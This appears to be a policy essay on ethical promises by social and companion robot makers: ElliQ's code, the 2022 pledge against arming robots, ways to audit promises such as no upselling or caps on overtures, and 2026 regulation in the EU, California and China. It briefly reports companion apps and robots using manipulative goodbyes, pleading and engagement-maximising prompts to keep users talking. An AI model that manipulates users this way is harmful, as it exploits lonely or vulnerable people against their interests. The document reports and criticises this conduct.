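Under its principle of transparency and authenticity, Intuition Robotics promises that ElliQ will never misrepresent itself as human. A tester can check this by asking ElliQ about its childhood, and the company gives up little by promising it, since customers already know they are renting a machine. The company also promises that users will "always be aware" that they are dealing with an AI, which is much harder to guarantee. Skuler told Wessling (2025), in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics*,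 that ElliQ constantly reminds its users of this, but a person with a failing memory may forget each reminder. The principle also leaves ElliQ free to act like a person in other ways. Skuler calls it "a friend and a roommate", a description that van Maris and colleagues, who want robots to stop imitating human social behaviour, would be unlikely to accept.

**Benevolence and wellbeing.** The company's principle is that ElliQ should always act in the user's best interest. This is too general for a buyer to hold the company to, because the company decides what that interest is and could describe almost any prompt as good for somebody. An engineer might still use the principle to argue against a bad feature.

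**A trustful relationship.** ElliQ's maker promises to "never exploit this relationship to upsell products or services". This is the firmest of the promises that could cost the company money, since a single sales pitch would break it. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* gives ElliQ's price as $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee. ElliQ talks every day to people who might need a hearing aid, and a hypothetical $200 commission on one sale would bring in more than three months' subscription fees.

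The same principle describes ElliQ's companionship as "free from commercial interests or ulterior motives", which no company that rents out a companion can literally promise. Intuition Robotics now also offers the technology behind ElliQ to companies that make robots, cars and smart environments, and advertises more than five million hours of real-world interaction as part of its experience. Some users may be surprised that their conversations helped to build a second business, even though this isn't upselling. It also matters whether the promises still apply when other companies use the technology. Unless a licence forbids it, a carmaker could accept a fee to have a car that sounds like a friend recommend a particular garage. The text that Berlinger and colleagues reproduce covers "any future developments", but the versions on the company's website omit that phrase.

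Under its code, ElliQ is supposed to put human connection first by encouraging contact with other people, and it "limits its overtures for interaction with the user on a daily basis". This could be the most expensive promise to keep, since a cap on overtures may lead more people to cancel. But the code gives no number, so a limit of 200 overtures a day would satisfy it.

The company's own figures suggest that any limit is high. It advertises more than 55 interactions per user per day, and Skuler told Wessling in 2025 that the robot starts about 60 per cent of them. Together these figures imply that the robot starts about 33 interactions a day, or one every half hour for someone awake for 16 hours. The estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different dates and an "interaction" may be only a greeting. ElliQ can also get attention quietly, with a light or a message on its screen,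 when it is less confident that the moment is right.

Berlinger and colleagues read the limit as a rejection of metrics that put time with an AI ahead of time with people. The company's home page does not fit that reading well, because it compares ElliQ's 55 interactions with 6.3 for ChatGPT and 2.8 for Alexa as evidence of a strong relationship. If the 55 include conversations that ElliQ started, a fairer comparison would use about 22.

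**Control of private data.** ElliQ's maker promises to share data only with "explicit and specific permission" and to make sure that users truly understand what they are agreeing to. It may lose customers among agencies and families who want reports. Its practice in earlier programmes looks weaker than this promise. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports that users consented to the gathering of their data, and to its sharing with partners, in this case the paper's authors, as part of the privacy policy and terms of service. Accepting a page of terms is hardly specific permission. The company may have changed its procedure since, so a buyer should ask.

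The promise about understanding has also become harder to keep. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) announces that the state's Medicaid programme will offer the robot to adults with physical disabilities or intellectual and developmental disabilities. Caregivers can use an app to monitor a person's engagement with ElliQ, set goals and receive updates. For some of these users, somebody will have to explain in simple words what the app reveals and check that the user can explain it back.

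**Etiquette and dignity.** ElliQ should notice who is present and take "extra precautions" with sensitive information. Berlinger and colleagues give a more specific example: ElliQ should not discuss medication in front of a guest. An inspector could test that in an afternoon by bringing a visitor. If the inspector had only the published wording, the company could argue that speaking more quietly was enough of a precaution.

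### The user's wishes and the robot's goals

In the introduction to its code, ElliQ's maker promises that "the wishes of the user guide all interactions and decision making". But under the code's benevolence principle, which covers ElliQ's power to "promote and drive human behavior change", the user's wishes should govern the robot's unprompted suggestions only "when possible".

The two fit together easily when the user has chosen the goal and feels like pursuing it. But a woman who has asked for help with walking more may want to stay in her chair on a wet day. ElliQ would be following one of her wishes whether it urged her to go out or dropped the subject. The company would have kept to its code either way, so the code doesn't protect her from being nagged.

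Skuler told Wessling that ElliQ should persuade users to act on their goals by bringing up the particular memory that will motivate them. It might mention the granddaughter's wedding at which a user hopes to dance. A good friend might do the same, but ElliQ would use software to choose the memory most likely to work.

Caregivers can also set goals if the user agrees. Berlinger and colleagues add that once a user has connected ElliQ to her healthcare professionals, those professionals set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders. She has then agreed to the connection rather than to each instruction. If she later refuses a drug, the code does not rank her refusal against her doctor's instruction.

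Sometimes the robot should disregard a wish. ElliQ cannot access a user's financial data even if she asks it to, which protects her from fraud and from her own mistakes. The word "all" in the introduction is therefore already inaccurate. A more accurate promise would be that the robot will accept a user's refusal for the rest of the day, with a short list of exceptions that she has been shown.

### What the preprint can show

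Berlinger and colleagues based their August 2026 preprint on a close reading of the code, Skuler's article about it, and an unpublished company guide to ElliQ's persona and character. Skuler and Gili Ilan, a product lead at Intuition Robotics, are two of the paper's seven authors, and they drafted or contributed to these documents. The paper discloses their involvement. A medical research foundation funded the work through a grant to three of the other authors.

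The arrangement has an advantage, since outsiders would probably not have seen the internal guide, which describes things that ElliQ would never say or do even if a user asked. The preprint is good evidence of how a small team turned particular disputes into general principles, and other makers could learn from it, but it doesn't show that ElliQ keeps to those principles. The researchers analysed no conversations and interviewed no users, so their account of how tactfully the robot behaves around other people describes what its makers intend. They also offer almost no criticism of the code, which is unsurprising because the chief executive helped to write the paper.

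Skuler wrote that the company preferred a code to "an internal 'ethics police' that must approve every feature or decision". Berlinger and colleagues compare this view with that of many scientists, who see research ethics boards as a slow procedure that stands between them and their work. The concern has some merit. In a small company, a committee that had to approve everything would delay harmless changes, and engineers might stop thinking about ethics because it had become somebody else's job.

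But a team without any such reviewer has to police itself on the promises that cost it money. If use falls and a product manager proposes a few more overtures a day, nobody has the job of refusing. One person with a veto over changes to the number of overtures and to who receives data could prevent this without having to approve every feature, and would slow the company down very little.

ElliQ had some outside review before its pilots, from the public agencies that hosted them. Berlinger and colleagues point out that products sold directly to consumers are unlikely to get such a review. A daughter who rents ElliQ for her father therefore has to rely on the code.

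### The figures on use and loneliness

The code includes promises of benefit as well as restraint. Intuition Robotics cites impressive results, but the figures all come from the company or from an agency that supplied the robots.

| People covered | Main results | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| 173 users in several North American programmes | 80 per cent felt less lonely with ElliQ; 56 per cent said it helped them connect to other people | A customer survey, in a paper with company employees among its authors |
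| 107 older New Yorkers with at least 30 days' use | 95 per cent "reduction in loneliness" | New York State Office for the Aging, which supplied the robots |
| New York's third-year evaluation, N = 834 | 94 per cent felt less lonely; 79 per cent felt more connected to the outside world | The same agency, as reported on the company's website |
| Current participants in a pilot in two Washington counties | 95 per cent reported less loneliness; about 60 interactions a day | A local agency on ageing, as reported in a company press release |

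The first survey is the easiest to assess because Broadbent and colleagues explain how it worked. The company approached 278 users and 173 replied. Those who replied had used the robot on more days than those who did not, so they were probably more satisfied with it. About 138 people said they felt less lonely. The true share among all 278 users was therefore between 50 per cent, if nobody who failed to reply felt less lonely, and 87 per cent, if all of them did. The sample excluded people who had given up the robot within the first month.

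ElliQ itself asked users the questions. Some of their answers may have been polite rather than frank, because it is awkward to tell a companion that it has not helped.

The "95 per cent reduction" presumably means that 95 per cent of the 107 people felt less lonely, since a survey would be very unlikely to show that loneliness itself fell by that much. Fortune (2023) reported that New York State planned to hand out 834 robots, so the "N = 834" for the larger New York figure on the company's website may count the people in the programme rather than those who answered the questions.

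None of the surveys compares ElliQ's users with similar people who had no robot. Someone who receives ElliQ soon after a bereavement may feel less lonely a year later anyway. Broadbent and colleagues call for randomized trials for this reason. The reports still deserve some weight. Fortune describes a New York widow who wondered whether she could have got through months of grief without the robot. When she fell, it rang her neighbour. Accounts like hers show that ElliQ can help a person a great deal, but they don't show how often it does.

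In the first survey, far more people said that ElliQ made them less lonely than said it connected them to others. New York's third-year results show the same gap, but smaller. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough. The gap is consistent with ElliQ relieving loneliness mostly by being company itself, which the fourth principle is meant to guard against.

ElliQ's prompts surprised or annoyed some users in the early programmes. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which people found proactive robots intrusive, patronizing or a threat to their independence. Broadbent and colleagues report that trust between ElliQ and its user can be classified by how often, how consistently and how deeply the person interacts with it. A company that measures trust this way will see a loss of trust when it succeeds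 in limiting how often the robot starts an interaction.

### A joint promise not to arm robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics published an open letter against arming robots. The promises in the full text, ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, vary widely in strength. The companies "will not weaponize" their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and they will not support others who do. They will review customers' plans "when possible". They will also "explore" technical features that might reduce the risk, which does not commit them to adopting any.

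Military Times (2022) picked out "when possible" as the phrase most likely to make readers sceptical. A maker that sells an expensive robot to a few hundred industrial customers can ask each of them how they plan to use it, while one that sells thousands of cheap robots online can say that such a review was never possible.

The letter's scope is narrow in other ways. The companies state that they do not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. They could also build a robot designed solely as a weapon without breaking the pledge, because it would not be general-purpose. Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand* welcomes the letter but notes that it would also allow unarmed robots to do surveillance for an army or the police. The letter binds Boston Dynamics, a Hyundai subsidiary that signed it, but not its sister company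 Hyundai Rotem, which the campaign group says was developing a legged robot with weapons.

The companies had good reasons to sign together. Videos of armed robots had been circulating, some of them featuring the signatories' own products, according to The Robot Report. Viewers who see a robot dog with a gun are unlikely to distinguish between brands, so one incident can damage every maker. Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, told Axios that the public needed to be able to trust robots, and that this required policy against people who misuse them (*Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*). By signing jointly, each company also gained assurance that five competitors would turn down orders for armed robots.

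But the letter gives no such assurance about companies that did not sign it, such as Ghost Robotics, which makes similar four-legged robots. Task & Purpose reported that Ghost regularly sold them to the US military, which was using them on patrols, and in 2021 the company had shown one carrying a rifle at an army conference. If the six companies refuse a buyer, that buyer can go to Ghost. Perhaps that is why the six companies asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse, since a law would also bind Ghost.

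### Unitree after the letter

In July 2022, before the Chinese company Unitree signed the letter, a video showed one of its four-legged robots firing a weapon that a Russian hoverbike maker had reportedly fitted. The letter did not prevent further cases. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying soldiers on an exercise. Kharon, a firm that researches security risks, describes a state television video of Unitree's technology from May 2024, 19 months after the letter.

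This does not prove that Unitree broke its promise. The company's Go2 model, launched in 2023, costs $1,600, and an army could buy such robots through a dealer and add the weapons itself. Unitree would have broken its promise if it had supplied the robots for that purpose or helped to arm them, but outsiders have little chance of finding out whether it did. Kharon reports that Beijing has restricted what people may publish about the military, so Unitree might break the law by disclosing what it knew, even to clear its name.

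The US government has treated Unitree as a military supplier anyway. In June 2026 the Pentagon added it to a list of 188 Chinese companies that it says support China's military (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*). The following month the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots. Beijing called the ban protectionism (Scripps News, 2026, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*).

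Neither measure enforces the letter. A government that competes with China has its own reasons for listing Chinese companies, and the import ban applies to new foreign humanoids regardless of what their makers have promised. This weakens the commercial case for such promises, because a foreign company that kept them would lose the American market too. Investors do not seem to have punished Unitree either. Martina describes demand for its shares in Shanghai as frenzied.

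Boston Dynamics has done more to make its promise enforceable. Under its *Ethical Principles*, the company serves government customers only if they keep to its terms of use, which prohibit weaponization, targeting and violating privacy and civil rights laws. A customer who mounts a gun on one of its robots therefore breaks a contract. The company still has to notice the breach and be willing to act against a customer it may value, but the contract gives it a remedy that a letter alone would not.

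### Promises from other makers of companion robots

Familiar Machines and Magic, whose founders include the former head of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, plans to sell a furry companion robot from 2027. Its co-founder Ira Renfrew told Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, that there would be "no business model that profits from your time and engagement". He wants to judge the robot by whether its owners become more connected to their own lives, not more attached to the machine.

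This promise, if the company keeps it, goes further than anything in ElliQ's code, because it rules out a source of income rather than a behaviour. But it is a remark to a journalist about a product nobody has bought yet. The company says prices will resemble the cost of owning a pet, and most of that cost is monthly. If owners pay monthly, the company will still profit from their attachment. The robot will also approach people who have sat still for a long time and invite them to get up, so its makers will face ElliQ's problem of how often to interrupt.

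UBTech's adults-only rule for its lifelike U1 robot is clear and loses the company some sales. Its description of the U1 as a companion rather than a romantic partner is a weaker commitment, because owners can ignore it.

| Maker | Promise | To whom | Cost to the maker | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition Robotics | Six principles, including no upselling, limited overtures and data sharing only by permission | Users, though relatives and agencies often pay | Lost commissions; possibly more cancellations and fewer buyers who want reports | The company; agencies reviewed ElliQ before hosting pilots |
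| The six signatories of the 2022 letter | Not to arm general-purpose robots or help others to | The industry and the public | Some military orders | Nobody under the letter; Boston Dynamics can enforce its own terms of use |
| Familiar Machines and Magic | No income from users' time and engagement | Future buyers | Unknown until it sets its prices | Nobody yet |
| UBTech | Sales of the U1 to adults only | Buyers and the public | Sales to families with teenagers | The company; possibly regulators later |

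Robot makers are most specific in the promises that require them to give up the least. The promise that ElliQ will never claim to be human rules out something its designers never wanted. The promise to limit the robot's overtures to users can affect subscription income, and it sets no numerical limit. The ban on upselling is the exception. It is clear even though it costs the company sales, which shows that a company can make such a promise when it wants to.

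Intuition Robotics could make its other costly promises equally clear in a few sentences. For example, it might state that ElliQ starts at most 15 conversations a day unless the user raises the limit, and that the user can restrict these to the medication reminders she has asked for. The figure of 15 is invented, and the company would have to work out the cost of its own limit before publishing it. It might also list everyone who receives a user's data and let her remove any of them by speaking to the robot.

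Users also need to know that the promises exist. The code is on a corporate website aimed at business partners, which an 85-year-old who got her ElliQ from a state agency may never visit. The robot could say aloud on its first day how often it will interrupt her and whom it will tell about her health.

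## Checking and enforcing a commitment

Intuition Robotics has promised never to upsell to ElliQ's users and to limit how often ElliQ approaches them each day. An inspector could not yet test either promise properly, because the company has not defined upselling or put a number on the limit. To make a promise testable, a maker has to specify what event would break the promise, what log the maker will keep, what sample somebody will examine, and what result counts as failure.

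### Turning two promises into tests

An upselling event could be defined as any remark by the robot that steers a user towards spending more money, unless she raised the subject. If she asks about hearing aids, the robot may answer, but favouring a brand that pays the maker counts as upselling. Suggesting a visit to a free lunch club does not. The maker should settle borderline cases, such as a paid upgrade to the robot or an offer sent to her daughter's phone, in writing before anyone looks at the data.

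An overture could be defined as any speech, movement, light or screen message the robot uses to try to start an interaction when nobody has addressed it for two minutes. A second attempt after silence counts as a second overture. Reminders the user has requested need a separate count, or the company could hide small talk among the medication prompts.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Never upsell | Limit overtures to 15 a day |
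|---|---|---|
| Log | The robot's side of each conversation, the software version, and every payment the company receives from a seller | The time and type of each overture, and whether the user answered |
| Sample | 300 conversations a month, which an outsider draws at random | Every user on every day |
| Failure | One confirmed event | Any day with more than 15 overtures |

A log of conversations can break the company's promise about private data. Even the robot's half of a conversation can reveal that a user is waiting for biopsy results. The maker should ask permission, remove names and delete the text after a fixed period. Intuition Robotics' *Building responsible AI* describes independent safeguards that check ElliQ's responses during and after generation. The maker could store less text by using a similar filter to flag remarks about products and saving only those, though inspectors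 would still need some unflagged remarks to find out what the filter misses.

The company can count overtures without transcripts, so it can count them for every user. It should not report only an average. If 4,900 users receive eight overtures a day and 100 receive 60, the average is about nine, which looks modest. An inspector can check the log by keeping a robot in a test flat for a week and comparing the log with a separate recording.

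A robot could also stay under the limit by making each conversation harder to end, as some companion apps do. Testers should therefore say goodbye to the robot 100 times and count how many of its replies discourage them from leaving.

### What 300 clean conversations prove

Suppose, in another invented example, that 5,000 people use a robot and each has 30 conversations a month, or 150,000 in total. An inspector draws 300 at random and finds no upselling. If a share *p* of all conversations contained upselling, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be:

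(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

When the true rate *p* is 1 per cent, the chance that all 300 conversations are clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The inspector can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of clean conversations gives almost the same answer, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

One per cent of 150,000 is 1,500, so the result is still consistent with up to 1,500 sales pitches a month. The true number may well be zero, but the test cannot prove that. To lower the limit to 150, the inspector would need to read 3,000 conversations and find no sales pitch in any of them, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

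These figures assume that readers recognise every pitch. If they miss half, finding none in 300 conversations means only that the rate is below about 2 per cent, or 3,000 pitches a month. Two people should therefore read each conversation independently, at least until the company knows how often they disagree.

If a company promises that its robot will never make a sales pitch, a single confirmed pitch breaks that promise. Finding one in a sample of 300 suggests about 500 over the whole month. The cause may be a language model error rather than a sales policy, which affects how the company should fix the problem, but the company should tell users in either case.

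### Pressure on a few vulnerable users

Random sampling works badly when a company, or software that has learned what sells, aims sales pitches at only a few people. Suppose the robot makes a pitch in every conversation with ten lonely users and in no others, for a total of 300 pitches a month, or 0.2 per cent of all conversations. A random sample of 300 conversations would miss them all about 55 per cent of the time.

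The inspector can do much better with the same amount of reading by sampling from a group of users who are likely to be at risk. Suppose the ten are among the 250 users who talk to the robot most. If the inspector picks 60 of those 250 at random and reads five conversations from each, the chance of including at least one of the ten is about 94 per cent. The method depends on guessing correctly who is at risk, so inspectors should vary the group from month to month, for instance by choosing people who have recently started spending more or those who live alone.

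Inspectors can also examine the company's accounts for commissions from sellers. Without commissions, the company has much less reason to upsell, and an accountant can check for them faster than anyone can read 3,000 conversations. Testers can pose as confused or grieving users, as consumer groups have posed as children to test toys. Relatives and home carers need somewhere to complain, because they may notice an unexpected parcel before any inspector does.

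### Who can enforce a promise

A test has little effect unless somebody can act on the result.

| Means | Who acts | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | An employee with a veto | Part of a salary | Managers overrule or replace her |
| Outside audit | Inspectors with access to the logs | About 50 hours a month for two people to read 300 conversations | The maker chooses the inspectors or limits what they see |
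| Certification | A certifying body | Fees and paperwork | The certificate covers a person or a process, not the robot's behaviour |
| Purchase conditions | Public agencies, insurers, care homes | Staff time, perhaps a higher price | The buyer never checks, or cannot afford to cancel |
| Contract terms | Users and business customers | Legal fees | Each user's loss is too small to sue over |
| Company form | Directors and shareholders | Less freedom to pursue profit | Users have no right to sue |
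| Continuity plan | A trustee or escrow agent | Money set aside in advance | Nobody has tested the plan |

Internal review is the cheapest check and can stop a bad change before it reaches a user. But the reviewer depends on the company for her job, so she should report to the board, and the company should publish how often managers overrule her. An outside auditor is more independent, but only if someone other than the maker appoints the auditor. A public agency that pays for the robots could do this.

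Certification usually provides limited assurance. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 sets out a process for considering values in design. Since July 2024, Austrian Standards, Austria's national standards body, has certified individuals in value-based engineering, the practical version of that process. This certificate shows that someone on the team knows the method. Even a certificate for a whole company would show only that it had followed the steps, and a company can follow them carefully and still produce a robot that constantly interrupts people.

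A quality mark for the robot itself would be more useful to buyers. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which van Wynsberghe co-founded, has worked with the consultancy Deloitte on such a mark. The mark should expire unless the maker repeats the tests after each major update to the robot's language model.

### Public payers and their leverage

Public payers have the most leverage over ElliQ's maker. At the consumer price, New York State's planned 834 robots would bring the company about $600,000 a year, though the state may pay a different rate. Berlinger and colleagues report that Washington State began Medicaid reimbursement for ElliQ in 2026. Public agencies reviewed the robot before its pilots, but an initial review cannot cover software released two years later.

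An agency could write the missing numbers into its contract. It might require a cap on overtures, a monthly audit, a list of everyone who receives users' data and a test after each update. It should also stop treating the number of interactions as a measure of success, because otherwise it would be paying for the same behaviour that the cap limits.

Cancelling the whole programme is a poor threat, because it would take the robot away from hundreds of people who may be attached to it. A smaller penalty is more believable. For example, the agency could withhold 10 per cent of the monthly fee until the maker passes the test again.

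### Contracts, consumer law and company form

A maker can put its promises into each user's contract and offer a fixed remedy, such as a month's free service for every confirmed sales pitch, so that the user would not have to prove her loss. The contract should also prevent the company from changing those promises without her agreement.

A promise on a company's website may have legal force. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the commission has used it against companies that broke their published privacy promises. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a code of conduct that a company says it follows can count as misleading consumers, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable. A maker that promises its robot will make at most 15 overtures a day therefore takes on more legal risk than one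 that promises its robot will be considerate, which may explain why companies prefer vague wording.

A company's legal form offers weaker protection. Flourish, the only app in the companion study that sent no manipulative goodbyes, belongs to a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, where many American firms register, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits, a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally 2 per cent, can sue to enforce that duty, so people who merely use the company's robots cannot.

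### Plans for the maker's closure

None of these methods helps much if the maker runs out of money. After Embodied's funding collapsed, the company had to improvise, releasing software that kept some Moxie robots talking. A maker can prepare for such a collapse while it is still solvent.

Suppose a company has sold 10,000 robots at $800 each, and each robot needs a server that costs $5 a month. If the company shut down, full refunds would cost $8 million, while another year of service would cost $600,000, or $60 per robot. A bankrupt company may be unable to pay for either, because lenders with a claim on its assets usually collect before customers do. The company should therefore put $60 into a separate trust when it sells each robot. The extra year would give families time to prepare a child or a confused parent for losing the robot.

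A robot can keep working after the money to support it runs out if someone else can get its code. The maker can deposit the robot's software, installation keys and instructions with an escrow agent, who releases them if the company closes. The deposit may be useless if the robot needs a language model that the maker had no right to pass on, or if the owner cannot install the software. Once a year, an outside technician should try to get a disconnected robot talking again using only the deposit.

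The plan also has to cover recordings, because whoever buys a failed company's assets may want years of private conversations. The maker should promise to delete the recordings unless each user agrees to the transfer.

### The law in December 2026

Several laws now cover promises that robot makers used to make voluntarily. None of the laws in the table bans ordinary upselling or limits the number of overtures.

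| Law | When it applies | Does it reach social robots? | Promises it makes compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Since 2 February 2025 | Yes, if they use AI | Not to manipulate people or exploit certain vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if AI interacts directly with people | To tell people that they are dealing with AI |
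| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Mobile robots generally; some tabletop robots may fall outside | To prevent injury and limit stress from working near the machine |
| California SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | Yes, if they can sustain a relationship with a user | To disclose AI where a reasonable person would be misled; to have a protocol for suicidal users |
| California SB 867 | From 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031 | Only toys for children under 16 | None, because it bans the toys |
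| China's Interim Measures | Since 15 July 2026 | Probably, if they offer continuing emotional interaction | To disclose AI, avoid inducing dependence, let users leave and give notice of closure |

### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The ban on manipulation carries the heaviest penalties. *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*, by Evans and Nance, puts the maximum fine at 7 per cent of a company's global annual turnover. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives examples close to social robots, including an AI toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges and a system that targets older people with deceptive offers.

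DLA Piper (2025) sets out three conditions for the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, have the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A robot that talks a confused man into spending his savings on useless supplements would probably meet all three. The ban probably would not cover a robot that earns a commission on a decent hearing aid, so ElliQ's promise never to upsell goes further than this law.

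Constant prompting is harder to classify. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission is likely to treat persuasion as lawful if the system is transparent, allows free and informed consent and obeys other laws. It lists unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive use as an example of exploitation. A robot that reminds its user to walk seems closer to lawful persuasion, while one that hints at a secret whenever the user says goodnight seems closer to exploitation. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the guidelines are not legally binding, so courts may draw the line elsewhere.

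### Telling people that the robot is a machine

The EU's transparency duty is easier to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic companion pets among the systems the duty covers. It also applies when the AI starts the exchange, as with proactive prompts.

One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the European Commission expects periodic reminders for older people and for products that encourage attachment. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself. The robot must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused in conversation. A maker can skip the notice only if it is obvious to the likely audience that the interaction is artificial, which is not the case for a pet robot that closely resembles a real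 animal.

The duty requires a robot to disclose that it is using AI, but it does not require a call-centre employee who speaks through the robot to disclose that a person has taken over. A maker that values honesty has to promise the second disclosure separately.

According to the European Commission, a care home that uses a robot with emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, because the home is a "deployer", an organisation that uses AI professionally. A daughter who sets up the same robot privately for her mother has no such duty under the EU AI Act, although the maker's duties still apply.

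### Later dates for high-risk systems and machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the start date of the transparency duty but postponed the stricter rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These uses include emotion recognition, so the rules may cover robots that read feelings from a face or voice. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Makers of systems that generate synthetic speech or text had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output if the systems were on sale before August 2026.

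The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery largely out of the AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. That regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (AREA, *Legislative Update July 2026*, 2026). The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to it, and these should apply by August 2028. In the meantime, the regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full, even without technical standards for AI (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*).

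Under those requirements, makers must take account of psychological stress from interacting with a machine, as well as collisions. Where relevant, a machine with some autonomy must respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is about to do. A guide robot that slides sideways without warning could therefore cause legal problems as well as seem impolite. A small tabletop companion may instead fall under the rules for household or radio equipment, so its maker needs to check whether it is excluded from these requirements.

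### California's chatbot and toy laws

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, was signed in October 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). It does not mention robots, but it defines a companion chatbot by what the software does. The current wording covers AI with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). Voice-activated speakers are exempt only if they do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response. A company that advertises its robot as a friend would find it hard to claim that exemption.

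California's law gives older users less protection than European law does. An operator must disclose that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Few reasonable people would mistake a robot shaped like a lamp for a human, so its maker may not have to tell a user whose memory is failing that it is artificial. In Europe, the same maker would probably have to remind her regularly. However, California lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages, so enforcement depends less on a busy regulator.

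SB 867 bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot. It defines a toy as any physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. Because of the word "or", a company that designed a talking teddy bear for play cannot avoid the ban by calling it a learning aid. A robot that helps children practise social skills is harder to classify. The ban makes no exception for toys with good safeguards, so even a maker that kept all its promises must leave the market.

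### China's rules on human-like AI

China's Interim Measures come closest to turning the promises of companion makers into law. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main duties. Providers may not induce emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions against their interests. They need consent to share conversations with third parties, unless another law allows it, and separate consent to train models on sensitive data. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This last rule would outlaw the pleading and hinting that researchers found in companion apps.

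According to City-Yuwa's full translation of the Measures (2026), providers must remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use, and must remind those who show signs of dependence that they are talking to AI. ElliQ's many short conversations might never trigger the two-hour reminder, so the reminder is a poor substitute for a cap on overtures.

The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, including through audio. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the draft's effect would depend heavily on which products it covered. The final text does not mention robots, but it seems to cover a talking companion robot. It probably doesn't cover a robot that only escorts residents to therapy, unless the robot's small talk develops into continuing emotional interaction. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*,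 describe the Measures as one layer of a framework in which separate standards for humanoids deal with physical safety.

Before launch, providers must submit a safety assessment that includes their protections for older people. Most other voluntary promises have no such outside check. The fines are small, and an order to stop the service would hurt a provider far more. Serious violations carry fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if a violation harms someone's life or health. The largest fine is less than the price of two of UBTech's cheapest U1 robots, which cost 119,800 yuan each.

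The final rules are also weaker than the December 2025 draft in one respect. The draft would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives (analysed in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*). The final text bans virtual relatives only for minors, so a company may still sell an older user a robot that speaks as a dead spouse.

### Whether promises lead to law or delay it

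People who favour voluntary commitments argue that companies can try out rules that lawmakers later adopt. Europe's AI legislation drew on principles that an expert group had published in 2019. In China, an industry appeal on companion robots came five months before the plan for a mandatory ethics standard. But the Interim Measures had appeared in April, before that appeal, so the industry may have been following the government.

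Voluntary codes can also supply detail that a law lacks. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice on transparency creates no new duties, but that following it is an adequate way to meet some of the AI Act's requirements. Under the Omnibus, if a company under investigation by the EU's AI Office offers commitments, the office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. This power covers only operators that the office supervises directly, which probably excludes most robot makers that rent a language model from another company.

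The best evidence that voluntary promises can delay regulation comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek stricter rules when companies took modest voluntary steps, and the effect was strongest when a whole industry took part. People may react differently when the promises concern robots that talk to their parents, but the result is a reason for caution about joint pledges.

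AI toys provide mixed evidence. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, justified California's ban by pointing to toys on sale without proper safeguards. The makers' assurances had failed, but they did not delay the law for long. Consumer researchers published worrying test results in 2025, and the governor signed the ban in September 2026, although the California Legislature had recorded opposition from the state's retailers. Weak self-restraint by some makers may even have led to a harsher law than the careful ones deserved.

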